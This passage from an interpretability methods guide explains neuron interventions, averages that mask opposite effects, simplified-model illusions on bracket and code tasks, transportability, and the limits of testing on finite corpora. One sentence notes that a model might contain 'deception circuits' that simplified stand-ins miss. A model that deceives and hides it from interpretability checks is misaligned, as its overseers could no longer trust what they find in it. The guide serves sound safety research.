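*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites Dombrowski and colleagues, who could change explanations of individual predictions arbitrarily by altering the input slightly, while the model's output stayed nearly the same. A researcher testing such explanations should therefore record both the output and the explanation after every edit.

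### 8. Intervene on the unit

The first seven steps show when the neuron is active, but the model might not use it. In 1,000 sentences of financial news, the researcher therefore fixes the neuron at its average value and measures the change in the logit of the correct next word. Suppose the logit falls by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.02 for other neurons that are active about as often. Then the neuron affects the model's predictions in these sentences.

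If changing a neuron's activation affects a model's output in one test, that doesn't show that the neuron is necessary or that it has the same effect elsewhere. In Joshi and colleagues' example, changing a model's activations makes it refuse a request. The result supports a claim about the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that this is the model's refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks.

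An intervention can also create conditions that never occur naturally. The researcher's neuron is usually inactive and sometimes strongly active, so it may almost never take its average value. Replacing its value with one from another real sentence would be safer. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, raise a similar problem for circuits. The usual test replaces the signals from everything outside the circuit, which changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit could then score highly because it works well with the altered inputs, even if the model doesn't normally use it.

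### Averages that hide opposite effects

The average fall of 0.30 might also be misleading. If the logit falls by 0.6 in 70% of the sentences and rises by 0.4 in the other 30%, the average change is

0.7 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.30

In a corpus with those shares reversed, it would be +0.10, and the researcher would conclude that the neuron does the opposite.

A 2024 forum post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes two real cases. One involved a standard test in which a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The repeated name comes first in half of the usual templates and second in the others. An SAE feature seemed important on average over all the sentences, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first.

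The other case involved steering answers to questions about gun rights. As the steering became stronger, the average answer moved smoothly in the intended direction, but the answers to a significant fraction of the questions moved the opposite way.

The post recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its mean. A researcher who suspects a particular cause, such as the order of the names, can also measure how much of the variance it explains. But trying many causes until one fits, or removing examples until the variance looks small, would be another way to find patterns in noise. The model can run on each text with and without the change, so plotting the effect for every example is a simple precaution.

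### The decision on the example

The researcher should reject her original claim, because outside financial news the neuron is almost never active on the five words. She can keep the narrower claim that, in financial news, the neuron is active on 90% of the occurrences of these words, and that the words account for 60% of its activity.

The results suggest a better explanation, that the neuron is active on words when they refer to money or investments. This fits the edited sentences and the lists from the other two corpora. But she thought of it after seeing these results, so she can't also use them to test it. She needs to freeze a new rule and start again from step 3 with corpora she hasn't used. Her claim about the intervention should include the share of sentences in which the effect was reversed.

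### The same test for simplified models

A word list is a simplified description of a neuron. Simplified versions of larger parts of a model can also fail on new data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They then simplified one part of each model and checked whether the model still made the same predictions.

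In one task, models read sequences of nested brackets and predicted which type of bracket would close next. The 200,000 training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening bracket. The original models were perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing they had seen in training, and nearly perfect on new patterns. On deeper nesting, they predicted about 75% of the brackets correctly.

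The part that Friedman and colleagues simplified was the second layer's attention, which finds the last bracket that is still open. It does this by comparing a vector at the current position, called a query, with a vector at each earlier position, called a key. They tried three simplifications:

- Singular value decomposition keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences vary most.
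- Clustering replaces each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones from the same sequences.
- One-hot attention puts all the attention on the best-matching position, and does not depend on any data.

With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right, so someone who studied the simplified model would have expected the original to fail there. Clustering had the same weakness. One-hot attention matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate and would have led someone to overestimate the original's accuracy.

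The second task was predicting the next character of computer code. The researchers trained larger models on Java functions, simplified one attention head at a time, and tested them on more deeply nested Java code and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models matched the originals better on Java than on the other languages, but deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The largest gaps between languages came when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. One head seems to copy earlier text, and reducing it from 64 to 16 dimensions left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The gaps were smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

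One likely reason is that a simplification based on variance discards whatever is rare in the original data. A feature of size 1 that is present at a share p of positions has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if it is present half the time, about 0.01 if it is present 1% of the time, and 0 if it never appears. The model's behavior on new text may depend on a direction the simplification dropped. Choosing the directions on more varied text should help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that some important features may be represented weakly everywhere. They studied only small models and simplified one part at a time.

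*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used a model's internal patterns on familiar data to predict which general rule it would follow on unfamiliar data. In models trained to form questions, a hierarchical attention pattern predicted that the model would also treat new sentences hierarchically. Such patterns could predict a model's rule even when the model didn't use them to apply it. But removing part of a model had effects on familiar data that correlated only weakly with its effects on unfamiliar data, so the intervention in step 8 also needs repeating on each corpus.

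*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, discusses the same difficulty with SAEs and other stand-ins. Even if researchers find no "deception circuits" in a stand-in, the original model might still contain one.

### When a finding can carry over to another population

Testing every corpus separately is slow, and it would be useful to predict where a finding will hold. Joshi and colleagues recommend borrowing the theory of transportability from causal inference. It was developed by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim to determine when an effect measured in one population applies to another. In the simplest case, the effect depends on some characteristic z, and the two populations differ only in how common each value of z is. Then

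effect in the new population = Σ_z (effect for z) × (share of z in the new population)

This works only if the effect for each z is the same in both populations and every z in the new population also occurs in the old one. A language model meets the first condition if z includes everything in the context that matters, because the model's weights don't change between corpora.

The same arithmetic applies to the precision of the word list. In step 7, the neuron was active on 92% of the listed words with a financial meaning and on 1% of those with another meaning. Suppose the researcher reads 100 occurrences of the words in a general newspaper and finds that 60 have a financial meaning. Before running the model, she can predict a precision of

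0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 1% = 56%

If the real figure is close to that, the neuron probably depends mostly on word sense. If it is 30%, the neuron must also depend on something else, such as whether the text is a headline. Recall is harder to predict, because it depends on every other word that activates the neuron.

This remains mostly a proposal in interpretability. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether such criteria can predict which prompts an edit to a model will affect before anyone makes the edit. They also discuss the pragmatic view that a method is good enough if it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that success on one task justifies a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on others. The pragmatic view still seems reasonable for someone who will use the method only on text similar to the test text.

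### What no finite set of corpora can establish

Passing on several corpora is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a researcher drew three corpora at random from all the kinds of text that matter, and her rule passed on all three. A rule that fails on 63% of those kinds of text would still pass all three tests 5% of the time, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Ten passes out of ten would rule out failure rates above 26% with the same confidence, and lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 passes out of 59. In practice, researchers use whatever corpora are easy to obtain, so even these limits are too optimistic.

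However many tests a rule passes, it may still fail on new text. A unit could behave as expected in every corpus tested, but differently after a phrase that none of them contains. Friedman and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids, and no number of these could have revealed that some cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

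A claim about all text has to come from the model's weights and design. A few such claims are possible, for example about GPT-2's vectors before the first attention layer and about which next token a neuron directly promotes. To guarantee what activates a neuron deeper in the network, we would have to reason about every possible context, and test corpora contain only some of them.
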